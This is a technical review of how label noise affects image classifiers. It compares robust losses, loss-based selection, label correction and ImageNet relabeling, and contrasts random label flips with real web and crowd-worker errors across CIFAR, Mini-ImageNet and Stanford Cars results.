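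On clean labels, the rules in the last three rows lost at most half a point, even though the perceptron's best epoch was around 109. The rules ranked the same on Fashion-MNIST, with other optimizers, and when each flipped label changed to one particular wrong class. All these experiments used the same small network.

Early stopping cannot recover more than the best-epoch accuracy. On MNIST, that restores nearly all the accuracy lost to label noise. On CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, it would still leave the ResNet-34 at 50%, while a ResNet-34 that Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained on clean labels reached 77%. Other remedies are meant to raise the peak accuracy or keep the network near it.

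### Robust losses

One option is to replace cross-entropy with a loss that gives less influence to pictures whose recorded label has a low probability under the network. Mean absolute error does this, but networks learn from it slowly. Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between the two. It equals (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network assigns to the recorded class and q is between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it equals mean absolute error up to a constant factor.

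Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose another mixture, α-MAE. It combines mean absolute error with a loss that subtracts the recorded class's raw score from the average raw score of all classes. The gradient of this second loss with respect to the raw scores is the same however improbable the recorded class is, so the network starts learning even with 100 classes. The table gives the mean test accuracy over three runs for an 8-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100.

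| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 51.9% | 32.6% | 77.3% | 47.8% | 29.0% | 14.7% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 93.5% | 74.3% | 56.3% | 39.9% | 61.4% | 56.4% | 46.3% | 21.5% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 47.9% | 16.7% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
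| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 81.8% | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 56.4% | 29.9% |

The cross-entropy row seems to show accuracy at the end of training, since its 69.7% at 40% noise is close to the last-epoch accuracy of the other study's ResNet-34 (71.3%) and far below that network's best accuracy (87.9%). On CIFAR-10, α-MAE's accuracy is 18 points higher than cross-entropy's at 40% noise and 30 points higher at 60%.

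α-MAE compares less favorably with the best epoch of plain cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, its accuracies of 88.2% and 81.8% are almost the same as the 87.9% and 82.5% that the ResNet-34 reached at its best epoch with plain cross-entropy. The networks differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a robust loss achieves about the same accuracy as well-timed early stopping on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, α-MAE was about 6 points better than the best epoch at both noise rates. It lowered accuracy on clean labels by 3 points, which fits the evidence that memorization helps on CIFAR-100.

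The schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, can matter as much as the loss. In the runs above, the steps shrank gradually throughout training. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept them large until the last 5% of training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 60% noise rose from 46.3% to 58.4% with generalized cross-entropy, higher than α-MAE with the gradual schedule, and from 29.0% to 35.6% with plain cross-entropy. Large steps probably keep disturbing the network's fit to individual pictures, which leaves it less time to memorize them. Testing a new loss under a single schedule may therefore give a misleading estimate of its benefit.

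### Selecting low-loss pictures

Because networks learn general patterns first, mislabeled pictures have a high loss early in training. Many methods use this to choose which pictures to train on. Baygorrea and Gomes measured how well loss separates mislabeled from correctly labeled digits on MNIST by comparing random pairs with one of each. The mislabeled digit had the higher average loss over the first 10 epochs in more than 99% of pairs at noise rates from 20% to 60%, and in 98% at a rate of 80%. When they averaged the loss over the first 50 epochs, the share at 80% noise fell to 72%, because by then the network had memorized many of the wrong labels.

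Loss is a weaker sign of a wrong label on the harder CIFAR pictures. In single runs with 50% label noise, Bathula and Joshi compared pairs of one mislabeled and one correctly labeled picture. The mislabeled picture had the higher loss in 84% of pairs for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and in 74% for a vision transformer. They measured this when the effective rank peaked, but memorization had already begun by then.

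*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) is the best-known method that selects pictures by loss. It briefly trains two networks on all the labels, then fits two bell curves to the pictures' losses, one for low losses and one for high. Pictures that probably belong to the low-loss curve keep their labels. The method replaces the other labels with the networks' own predictions, so those pictures still contribute to training. Each network sorts the pictures for the other, because a network trained on its own selection would reinforce its own mistakes.

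More recent methods select in other ways, for example by checking whether a network's predictions stay the same when the picture changes slightly. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) compares several of them on CIFAR-100 and averages their accuracy over the last ten epochs. Three of the stronger ones scored as follows:

| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise |
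|---|---|---|---|
| NPN | 62.8% | 56.3% | 31.7% |
| UNICON | 55.1% | 55.1% | 31.5% |
| Jo-SRC | 58.2% | 51.3% | 23.8% |

UNICON's accuracy was the same at 20% and 50% noise, but all three methods dropped sharply at 80%, when only about 100 of the 500 pictures in each class still had a correct label. Removing wrong labels does not restore the correct ones lost to flipping. Decoupling, another method in the comparison that selects pictures, scored only 33% at the lowest noise rate, so selection does not guarantee a good result.

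### Correcting labels with a few clean pictures

Other methods try to repair the labels. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) adds TRACE, a way of judging whether a proposed correction can be trusted, to an existing method. With 20% of the labels moved to one particular wrong class, it reports that accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.6% to 80.1% on CIFAR-100. These scores are higher than those Lemire Paquin and colleagues got from cross-entropy networks trained on clean labels. The networks and training recipes differ, so better training in general probably accounts for part of the difference.

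The study with the ResNet-34 runs also proposes a correction method that requires 5,000 correctly labeled pictures. The main network first trains on the noisy labels for 40 epochs. A much smaller network then learns from the correctly labeled pictures to predict the right label, given the recorded label and the main network's representation of a picture. It relabels the training set every five epochs. The method combines the new corrections with earlier ones and with the original label, so one bad round of corrections does little damage.

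With random flips, this method ended training 9 to 25 points above plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. Its lead over the best epoch of plain cross-entropy was only 1 to 2 points there and 1 to 2.4 points on CIFAR-100. Using 5,000 clean images to decide when to stop plain cross-entropy training could give most of the benefit. With only 1,000 clean images on CIFAR-100, the method finished below the best epoch of plain cross-entropy at all three noise rates, by 6 points at the highest rate.

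The correction method is much more useful for errors with a pattern. The table compares three kinds of artificial errors on CIFAR-10 at a nominal rate of 40%.

| Kind of error | Cross-entropy, best epoch | Cross-entropy, last epoch | Label correction, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 87.9% | 71.3% | 88.7% |
| Flips to one similar class | 90.0% | 79.9% | 92.6% |
| Errors that depend on the picture | 82.7% | 54.5% | 91.1% |

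Accuracy is higher when labels are flipped to one similar class than when they are flipped at random, partly because flips to a similar class usually affect only half of CIFAR-10's classes. When the flip rate rises from 40% to 60%, most labels in the affected classes are wrong, and the correct label is no longer the most common one. The best-epoch accuracy of plain cross-entropy then falls by 18 points to 72.0%, compared with a 5-point fall for the same increase in random flips. Label correction still reaches a final accuracy of 93.0%, because it can infer the correct labels from the clean images.

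At a 40% error rate, label errors that depend on the image do the most damage. Early stopping helps with random flips because the network learns the general patterns before it learns the errors. If the errors follow a pattern in the images, the network can learn them early in training together with the general patterns, and then no stopping point separates the two.

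## Training on real wrong labels

Random flips are a poor substitute for the errors that people and search engines make, because they can do more harm or less. In one experiment, a network trained to recognize car models got only 9% of the test pictures right when researchers flipped 60% of its training labels, but 66% when the same share of its training pictures were wrong results from a web search. On CIFAR-10, crowd workers' errors lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points more than artificial errors with the same noise rate and the same confusions between classes.

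For a long time, researchers could study real errors only at whatever rate a dataset had. WebVision, for example, contains 2.4 million pictures found by searching Google and Flickr for ImageNet's 1,000 class names. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, trained the network Inception-ResNet-v2 on WebVision and got 61.7% accuracy on ImageNet's validation set. The same network reaches about 80% when trained on ImageNet's own training set, which is only about half as large. Nobody knows how many of WebVision's labels are wrong, and its pictures also differ from ImageNet's in other ways, so the gap is a poor measure of how much the errors reduce accuracy.

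### Web errors at a controlled rate

Jiang and colleagues built training sets with known shares of real label errors from the web. They started from Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes in pictures 84 pixels wide, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes, each a particular make, model and year. They searched Google Images for every class name and also used the training pictures themselves as queries. After removing near-copies of the test pictures, they asked three to five people whether each result's label was correct and took the majority answer. From about 800,000 answers on 212,588 pictures, they got 54,400 mislabeled pictures for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars.

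For a noise rate of 20%, they replaced 20% of the pictures in each class with pictures that a web search for that class had wrongly returned, and left the labels alone. Random flipping changes the labels instead. They made ten versions of each dataset this way, with rates from 0% to 80%, and ten matching versions with random flips. For Mini-ImageNet, the web version has 50,000 pictures and the flipped version 60,000, because searches for a few classes, such as hot dogs, returned too few wrong pictures.

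The table gives the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 on correctly labeled test images, at the best point in training and at the end. The network either started with random parameters ("from scratch") or had already been trained to classify ImageNet images ("fine-tuned").

| Dataset and training | Noise rate | Flips, best | Flips, last | Web errors, best | Web errors, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
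| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 0% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| | 20% | 63.0% | 58.0% | 68.3% | 60.3% |
| | 60% | 44.6% | 26.0% | 57.6% | 49.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0% | 85.1% | 83.3% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| | 20% | 83.5% | 74.0% | 82.9% | 76.1% |
| | 60% | 80.5% | 40.9% | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 0% | 90.5% | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| | 20% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
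| | 60% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 0% | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| | 20% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| | 60% | 47.5% | 32.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |

Web errors did much less damage than flips when the network trained from scratch. The difference is largest on Stanford Cars, which has about 42 training pictures per class. At 60% noise, the web-error and flipped versions both keep about 17 correctly labeled pictures per class, so the 57-point difference between them must come from the mislabeled pictures.

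Fine-tuning made the network much less sensitive to both kinds of error. The Mini-ImageNet results exaggerate this benefit, because the network had already learned the same 100 classes from ImageNet and only had to avoid forgetting them. At its best point in training, the fine-tuned Mini-ImageNet network did slightly better with random flips than with web errors, but by the end of training it did much worse with flips. The apparent advantage of web errors over flips therefore depends partly on when training stops.

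The mislabeled pictures came from the web and the correctly labeled ones from the original datasets, so a network might have learned to tell the two sources apart. Jiang and colleagues checked this with a version in which all the pictures came from the web, and with another that left out pictures found by image-to-image search. In every version, final accuracy varied less than half as much across the ten noise rates as it did with random flips.

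### Findings that did not carry over

Accuracy dropped much less late in training with web errors than with random flips. At 60% noise on Stanford Cars, the fine-tuned network fell 15 points from its peak accuracy with flips but only 2 with web errors. Jiang and colleagues concluded that networks may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web, and that early stopping may do little good in that case.

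The advice about early stopping follows from the results, but the explanation is less certain. Accuracy would also drop only slightly late in training if the network still learned general patterns first and then memorized the mislabeled pictures without much harm to its other predictions. Stanford Cars shows almost no late drop even with random flips when training starts from scratch, probably because the network never learned much in the first place.

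Training methods that work well against random flips helped less with web errors. Jiang and colleagues developed MentorMix, which gives less weight to pictures with a high loss and trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. On Mini-ImageNet at 50% noise, trained from scratch, it raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points with flips and by 2.4 points with web errors. The ranking of methods could also change. Dropout, a much older technique, switches off random parts of a network during training. For networks trained from scratch on Stanford Cars, MentorMix beat dropout by 5 points with flips but trailed it by half a point with web errors, averaged over the ten noise rates.

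*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) reports that its own method and every other method it tested also gained less on real errors than on artificial ones. It suggests that real errors tend to involve borderline pictures. Such errors are hard to detect, but memorizing them only slightly shifts the network's boundary between two classes, so a method has less lost accuracy to recover. This explanation fits the web errors well, but it fits the errors people made on CIFAR-10 less well, because those lowered accuracy considerably.

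### Crowd workers' labels for CIFAR

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had people label the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 again. Three Mechanical Turk workers independently chose one of the ten classes for each picture. They worked through batches of ten pictures for 3 cents a batch, with a two-minute limit and a bonus for those who did more than the average number. The researchers blocked people who answered in a fixed pattern but never used the original labels to reject anyone's work. The result, CIFAR-10N, comes in several versions:

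| Version of CIFAR-10N | How the label is chosen | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Majority vote, or a random pick if all three workers differ | 9.0% |
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% |
| Worst | A wrong answer if any worker gave one | 40.2% |

The noise rates count disagreements with CIFAR-10's original labels, which are nearly all correct. The 40% version is somewhat artificial. People made all the errors in it, but it was built by keeping a wrong label whenever there was a choice, which requires knowing the correct labels and is something nobody collecting labels would do.

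The pay and rules had a large effect on the noise rate. In CIFAR-10H, an earlier set with about 50 votes per test picture, only about 5% of the votes are wrong. That project set no time limit and removed participants who did badly on easy pictures. Even within CIFAR-10N, the first worker's error rate ranged from 13% to 24% across ten batches of pictures. The researchers assigned pictures to the batches at random, so this difference must come mostly from the workers.

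CIFAR-100 was harder to label, since people took five to six minutes per picture when choosing among all 100 classes. Wei and colleagues therefore had one worker per picture choose first among 20 groups and then among the four to six classes in the chosen group, with an example picture for each. In the resulting CIFAR-100N, 40.2% of all labels differ from the original ones, and 25.6% of all labels are in the wrong group. Most of the errors are therefore between groups, whereas the common flipping rule for CIFAR-100 changes labels only within a group.

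Some of these differences are not mistakes, because the worker's answer also fits the image. CIFAR-100 has many pictures of a man holding a flatfish that are labeled "flatfish", and workers tended to answer "man". They used "man" more than 750 times, although only 500 training pictures have that label. The 40.2% therefore includes multi-label images like these.

### Whether the errors depend on the picture

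A transition matrix can describe workers' errors fully only if every picture of a class has the same chance of each wrong label. The workers' error rates cast doubt on this. If each worker had a 17.7% chance of error on every picture, independently of the others, at least two of the three would be wrong on 8.3% of the pictures, so the majority vote would be wrong on at most 8.3%. Its actual error rate is 9.0%. Workers must therefore have tended to make errors on the same pictures, although differences between classes and batches could explain some of this.

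Wei and colleagues tested whether workers' errors depend only on a picture's class. They trained a ResNet-34 on the original labels and used its internal representations to sort the pictures of each class into five clusters of similar pictures. For each cluster, they calculated how often workers gave each label. They then generated sets of artificial labels from the workers' overall transition matrix and calculated the same frequencies for each set. If errors depended only on the class, the workers' frequencies would differ from the artificial ones no more than the artificial sets differ from each other.

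The workers' labels differed far more. For CIFAR-10N, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance was about 2 in 10<sup>36</sup>, and the test found a dependence on the picture in every class except "automobile". For CIFAR-100N, the test found a dependence in about half of the classes. Each CIFAR-100N class has only about 100 pictures per cluster, so the test may have missed weaker dependence in the other classes. The tiny probability is strong evidence that the dependence exists but doesn't measure its strength.

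To compare the effects on accuracy, Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on the workers' labels and on artificial labels with the same transition matrix, so both sets had the same noise rate and confused the same classes equally often. The table gives the results for ordinary cross-entropy and for DivideMix, which replaces suspicious labels with the networks' own predictions.

| Label set | Noise rate | Cross-entropy, workers' labels | Cross-entropy, artificial labels | DivideMix, workers' labels | DivideMix, artificial labels |
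|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, aggregate | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random 1 | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

A network trained with cross-entropy on the original CIFAR-10 labels reached 92.9% accuracy. Artificial label errors at a 9% rate lowered accuracy by less than a point, while the workers' errors at the same rate lowered it by five points. The network also memorized the workers' errors more readily than the artificial ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people tending to mislabel ambiguous or misleading pictures, for which the wrong label looks plausible.

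The difference was only about a point on CIFAR-100, and DivideMix nearly removed it on CIFAR-10. One method, ELR, did 1.6 points better on the workers' labels than on the artificial ones at the highest noise rate. A careful training method can therefore make up for most of the difference between real errors and class-dependent noise, at least on small images and at these noise rates.

These experiments do not show whether workers' errors are worse than uniform flips, because the artificial labels copied the workers' confusions between classes. The 77.7% accuracy with the workers' labels lies between the best-epoch and last-epoch accuracies of the label-correction study's ResNet-34, which was trained with a nominal 40% of random flips. The training recipes differ, so this comparison does not settle the question either.

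### What the noise rate leaves out

Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ in which classes the errors confuse. With 100 classes and 40% uniform flips, the correct label is about 150 times as common as any particular wrong one. In CIFAR-100N, by contrast, most classes have fewer than four common wrong labels, and for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars the most common label is wrong. A network that learns those labels perfectly will misname most streetcars, and stopping early or using a symmetric loss will not prevent these errors.

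Some researchers therefore flip labels according to the mistakes of a trained classifier. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), a ResNet-50 supplies a confusion matrix T, which records how often it mistakes class a for class b, and a label changes from a to b with probability

η · exp(T_ab) / Σ exp(T_ak),

where the sum runs over all classes k other than a. This keeps the overall noise rate at η, but how realistic the flips are depends on the units of T. Suppose the classifier mistakes 20% of cats for dogs and 1% for trucks. If T holds shares, "dog" is only about 1.2 times as likely as "truck", which is nearly uniform noise. If T holds counts, such as 200 and 10 out of 1,000 cats, practically every flipped cat becomes a dog.

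The noise rate also doesn't show which pictures in a class are mislabeled. Suppose 20% of all deer pictures are labeled "horse". If the errors are spread evenly, every kind of deer picture is labeled "deer" four times out of five, and a network that learns the most common label for each kind gets all the deer right. But if the errors all fall on the quarter of the pictures that show deer without antlers, 80% of those are labeled "horse". The transition matrix is the same, but the network learns that deer without antlers are horses and gets a quarter of the deer wrong. Such uneven errors probably explain much of the gap between the workers' labels and the artificial ones on CIFAR-10.

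Finally, a mislabeled picture may show none of the benchmark's classes. Jiang and colleagues found this often among the web errors, where a search for "ladybug" returned flies and other insects that have no class in Mini-ImageNet. A fly labeled "ladybug" may make the network worse at recognizing ladybugs, but it doesn't teach the network to misname any of the other 99 classes. A random flip does, because the flipped picture always shows a listed class. At 60% noise, a network trained on flipped labels sees the wrong name on 60% of the pictures of every car model. With web errors, most pictures of a listed model probably still have the right name, and the main harm is that there are fewer of them.

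ImageNet also has many such pictures, though perhaps somewhat fewer than the 3.8% of the validation set that ReImageNet's annotators counted. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) had annotators recheck 2,597 pictures that ReImageNet's team had marked as uncertain or as showing no listed class, and found that 37% did show a listed class. Most of the 2,597 had been marked uncertain, so the 37% is better evidence about that group than about the 3.8%.

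Random flips overstate the harm of real label errors when many of the mislabeled pictures show things outside the list of classes, as with pictures collected by web search. The overstatement grows with the noise rate and the length of training, and is largest when each class has few pictures. Flips understate the harm when errors are concentrated in particular kinds of pictures or when one class is often mistaken for another, as happens when people label blurry pictures in a hurry. Flips also tend to exaggerate the benefit of early stopping and of methods that filter by loss, because randomly flipped labels are unusually easy to detect. For this reason, *Step-E* (2025), which proposes a method for removing suspicious pictures during training, tests it on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N instead of on random flips.

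### Repairing ImageNet's training labels

The reverse experiment is to repair a dataset's existing errors, retrain the model and measure how much its accuracy improves. ImageNet's training set has 25 times as many pictures as its validation set, so researchers have used models to make the repairs. Deleting pictures suspected of being mislabeled has typically raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and giving each picture several labels has raised it somewhat more.

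Beyer and colleagues cleaned the training set with BiT-L, one of the best classifiers of the time. They used ten-fold cross-validation, so that BiT-L never classified a picture it had trained on, and deleted every picture whose recorded label disagreed with BiT-L's prediction. This left about 90% of the set. The table shows the accuracy of two networks, each trained once on the full set and once on the cleaned set, measured against the original validation labels and against their ReaL labels.

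| Network | Epochs | Original labels, all pictures | Original labels, cleaned set | ReaL, all pictures | ReaL, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 76.0% | 76.4% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 270 | 76.9% | 77.8% | 82.9% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 900 | 75.9% | 77.4% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 78.0% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 270 | 78.3% | 79.6% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
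| ResNet-152 | 900 | 77.1% | 79.0% | 82.3% | 84.4% |

Cleaning helped more the longer the networks trained, as one would expect if they memorize wrong labels late in training. But accuracy also fell between 270 and 900 epochs for networks trained on the cleaned set, so either many errors remained or long training lowers accuracy for other reasons. Beyer and colleagues also tried a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which lets a network assign several classes to a picture. ResNet-50 trained with this loss on the cleaned set reached 78.5% accuracy after 900 epochs.

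Like other detectors, BiT-L must have flagged some correct labels and missed errors that it had learned itself. Deleting the flagged images therefore removed some correctly labeled ones along with the mislabeled ones, and the measured gain is the net effect. A perfect repair might produce a larger gain.

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, corrected the labels instead of deleting pictures. They also considered errors that training itself creates. In each epoch, the usual procedure trains the network on a random crop of each picture, which may cover as little as 8% of its area. They estimated that 8% of these crops miss the labeled object entirely. If a picture of an ox also shows a barn, the crop may contain only the barn, but the network is still trained to answer "ox".

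Their method, ReLabel, uses EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier that had also learned from 300 million extra pictures. It scores the classes separately for each cell of a 15-by-15 grid over the picture. During training, the software averages the scores of the cells inside each crop, and the network learns from the resulting mix of classes, which might be mostly "barn" with a little "ox". Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with several kinds of labels:

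| Training labels | Accuracy, original validation labels |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2's top class for the whole picture | 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2's top class for each crop | 78.4% |
| Several classes for the whole picture | 78.5% |
| Several classes for each crop (ReLabel) | 78.9% |
| Original labels with label smoothing | 78.0% |
| Original labels, Beyer and colleagues' cleaned set | 78.1% |

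Replacing every label with the best guess of a strong model, EfficientNet-L2, did not improve ResNet-50's accuracy. This test cannot settle whether ImageNet's plain mistakes do little harm, because EfficientNet-L2 had learned its classes from the same training labels and probably repeated many of their mistakes. The quality of the model's labels also mattered, since ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 76.1% when the much weaker EfficientNet-B1 supplied them.

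Label smoothing takes a tenth of the weight from the recorded class and spreads it evenly over the others. It uses no information about which labels are wrong, yet it improved accuracy almost as much as deleting the suspicious pictures. Training on the cleaned set did not improve accuracy on the ReaL labels in these runs, although Beyer and colleagues had measured a gain of 0.8 points after 270 epochs. The benefit of deletion is apparently small enough to depend on the training recipe.

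ReLabel also raised accuracy on ReaL, from 83.6% to 85.0%. Not all of this gain comes from repairing labels, because a network trained on another network's scores also learns from them which classes look alike. When Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to imitate EfficientNet-B7 on every crop, it reached 79.0% on the original validation labels, about the same as ReLabel, but took almost six times as much computing time.

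The most recent attempt, *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (Chen, Harun and Kanan, 2026), automatically generates several labels per picture for all 1.28 million training pictures. The software first finds separate objects without using any labels, then assigns classes to them. According to Papernotes' summary, training on these labels raised accuracy on ReaL by 2.0 points. The gain was 4.2 points on COCO, where a network has to name all the kinds of objects in a scene. The larger gain on COCO suggests that the extra labels mainly teach a network to recognize several objects at once, which ImageNet's usual accuracy score barely reflects.

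The gain from better training labels also varies with the network. With ReLabel, accuracy on the original validation labels rose by 0.8 points for ResNet-18, 1.4 for ResNet-50 and 2.6 for ResNet-101, while three versions of EfficientNet gained between 0.7 and 1.1.

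## Comparing network designs under label noise

Label errors harm some networks more than others, and several groups have measured this by training different fixed designs on the same noisy labels. In most of their experiments, the design that does best on clean labels also does best at noise rates of 20% and 40%, and often at 60%. The ranking tends to change when the noise rate is 80% or more, when training data are scarce, or when a network memorizes its labels without any protection against errors. Pretraining seems to matter more than the type of network.

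### Matching a network to its task

Li and colleagues give the most developed explanation of why designs differ. They argue that a network resists label noise when its structure suits the true task better than it suits the pattern of errors. They call this fit "alignment" and measure it by the number of training examples a network needs to learn each.

Suppose a network consists of n modules in a row, such as layers or blocks, and the task breaks down into n matching steps. Let M_j be the number of examples that module j needs to learn step j to a chosen precision with a chosen reliability. Then

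alignment = max(M_1, ..., M_n),

and a smaller number means a better fit. The definition takes the maximum because the hardest step determines how many examples the whole network needs. Nobody knows how to break "name the object in this photograph" into exact steps, so for photographs n is 1 and alignment is simply the number of examples that the whole network needs. The hypothesis then says that a design that learns the clean task from fewer examples will also learn better features from noisy labels.

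Li and colleagues measure the quality of a network's features, the numbers its late layers compute for each picture. They train the network on noisy labels, freeze it, and then use a small set of correct labels to fit a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. The classifier's accuracy on new pictures shows how much the features reveal about the true classes.

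They also prove that good features survive label noise when the true and recorded labels depend on the same features and a linear classifier can recover the true label from those features. Class-dependent noise meets the first condition. But the proof also assumes that the modules train one after another, each with the correct output of its own step as a target. Ordinary training uses only the final labels, including the wrong ones. Much of the conclusion follows from this assumption, so the evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from the experiments.

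### Convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons

Li and colleagues trained a 4-layer multilayer perceptron, a 9-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR images with randomly flipped labels. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so it can recognize an ear wherever the ear appears. A perceptron has separate parameters for every pixel position and has to learn to recognize an ear separately at each one, which makes it much worse at classifying photographs.

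The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs. "Linear" means a linear classifier on the features of the network trained with DivideMix. Each flip picks a label from all ten classes, including the correct one, so a stated rate of 80% makes 72% of the labels wrong.

| Network | Training | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Cross-entropy | 51.8% | 41.0% | 32.5% | 25.6% |
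| | DivideMix | 62.2% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 28.1% |
| | Linear | 38.6% | 38.6% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| 9-layer convolutional | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 55.7% | 27.5% | 17.1% |
| | DivideMix | 94.5% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| | Linear | 94.5% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 84.4% | 58.5% | 27.3% | 17.2% |
| | DivideMix | 95.7% | 94.4% | 92.9% | 75.4% |
| | Linear | 96.0% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 83.8% |

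With plain cross-entropy, the convolutional networks lead the perceptron at 20% and 50% label noise, so they would very probably lead at 40% too. The perceptron leads at 80% and 90%. On CIFAR-100, it leads only at 90%, where all three networks score below 5%.

The perceptron leads at high noise rates only when the networks are trained to the end without protection against label noise. With DivideMix, the ResNet-18 beats the perceptron by 58 points at 80% noise. DivideMix barely helps the perceptron there, probably because a weak network supplies poor replacement labels. The perceptron's lead is also hard to attribute to its small size, because although it has about 2.1 million parameters compared with 4.4 million in the 9-layer network, the two also differ in type.

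The ranking of the two convolutional networks is less stable. With cross-entropy, ResNet-18 leads by about 3 points at 20% and 50% noise, and the two are level at higher rates. With DivideMix, ResNet-18 leads on CIFAR-10 up to 80% noise and falls behind at 90%, but it leads at every rate on CIFAR-100.

### Good features behind wrong answers

A network trained with some wrong labels can learn excellent features and still have poor test accuracy, because the errors may damage only the last step, which maps features to classes. This is clearest when labels are flipped to one particular wrong class. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, with linear classifiers fitted on its features using 500 correct labels per class for CIFAR-10 and 50 per class for CIFAR-100.

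| Benchmark | Flip rate | Cross-entropy | DivideMix | Linear classifier on DivideMix features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 76.9% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 54.7% | 56.2% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 63.6% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 45.2% | 55.2% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 76.1% |

On CIFAR-100, these flips move a label to the next class in the list. At an 80% flip rate, four out of five pictures in each class have the same wrong label. The network trained with DivideMix got 0.2% of the test pictures right, less than the 1% expected from guessing. It had learned to tell the classes apart but gave nearly all of them the wrong label. The linear classifier reached 76.1%, close to the 77.1% that the same design reaches when trained on clean labels. With only ten correct labels per class, it still reached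 73.8%.

A linear classifier trained on a network's features can also be less accurate than the network itself. At 20% random flips on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on the perceptron's features scored 38.6%, while the perceptron scored 62.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that noisy training makes a poorly matched network's features harder for a linear classifier to separate. They also had to constrain the linear classifier for perceptrons, because it otherwise fitted the few correct labels too closely. The measure therefore depends on how easily a linear classifier can use the features as well as how much information they hold.

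Li and colleagues also tested this on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs in which an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong. DivideMix alone reached 74.8% accuracy. Further training on the dataset's roughly 50,000 verified labels, followed by a linear classifier, raised this to 80.5%. Some of the gain comes from retraining the features.

### A task that suits the perceptron

If a network resists label noise because its design suits the task, a perceptron should do better than a convolutional network on a task suited to perceptrons. Li and colleagues built such a task by coloring a single pixel pink in each CIFAR-10 picture and making the pixel's position the correct label. Both designs can learn this task perfectly, but the perceptron needs far fewer examples. The researchers then replaced some labels with the picture's original class, such as "cat", so that the errors followed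 a pattern that convolutional networks learn easily.

| Labels replaced | Perceptron, cross-entropy | Convolutional, cross-entropy | Perceptron, linear | Convolutional, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% | 100% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 31.1% | 13.2% | 98.7% | 10.7% |

The perceptron leads at every noise rate, the opposite of the usual order on photographs. At 75% noise, its features still predict the pixel's position perfectly, while those of the convolutional network do little better than guessing. The test is hard for this particular convolutional network because its last step averages each feature over all positions, which tends to discard information about location. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with networks that process graphs instead of images.

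On real benchmarks, a design that is good at recognizing objects may also be good at learning the mistakes people make when labeling similar classes.

### Width and parameter count

ResNet-18 outperformed ResNet-50 on ImageNet's relabeled test images. One proposed explanation was that smaller networks are less able to learn the patterns in wrong labels, but training experiments that vary only network size give more complicated results.

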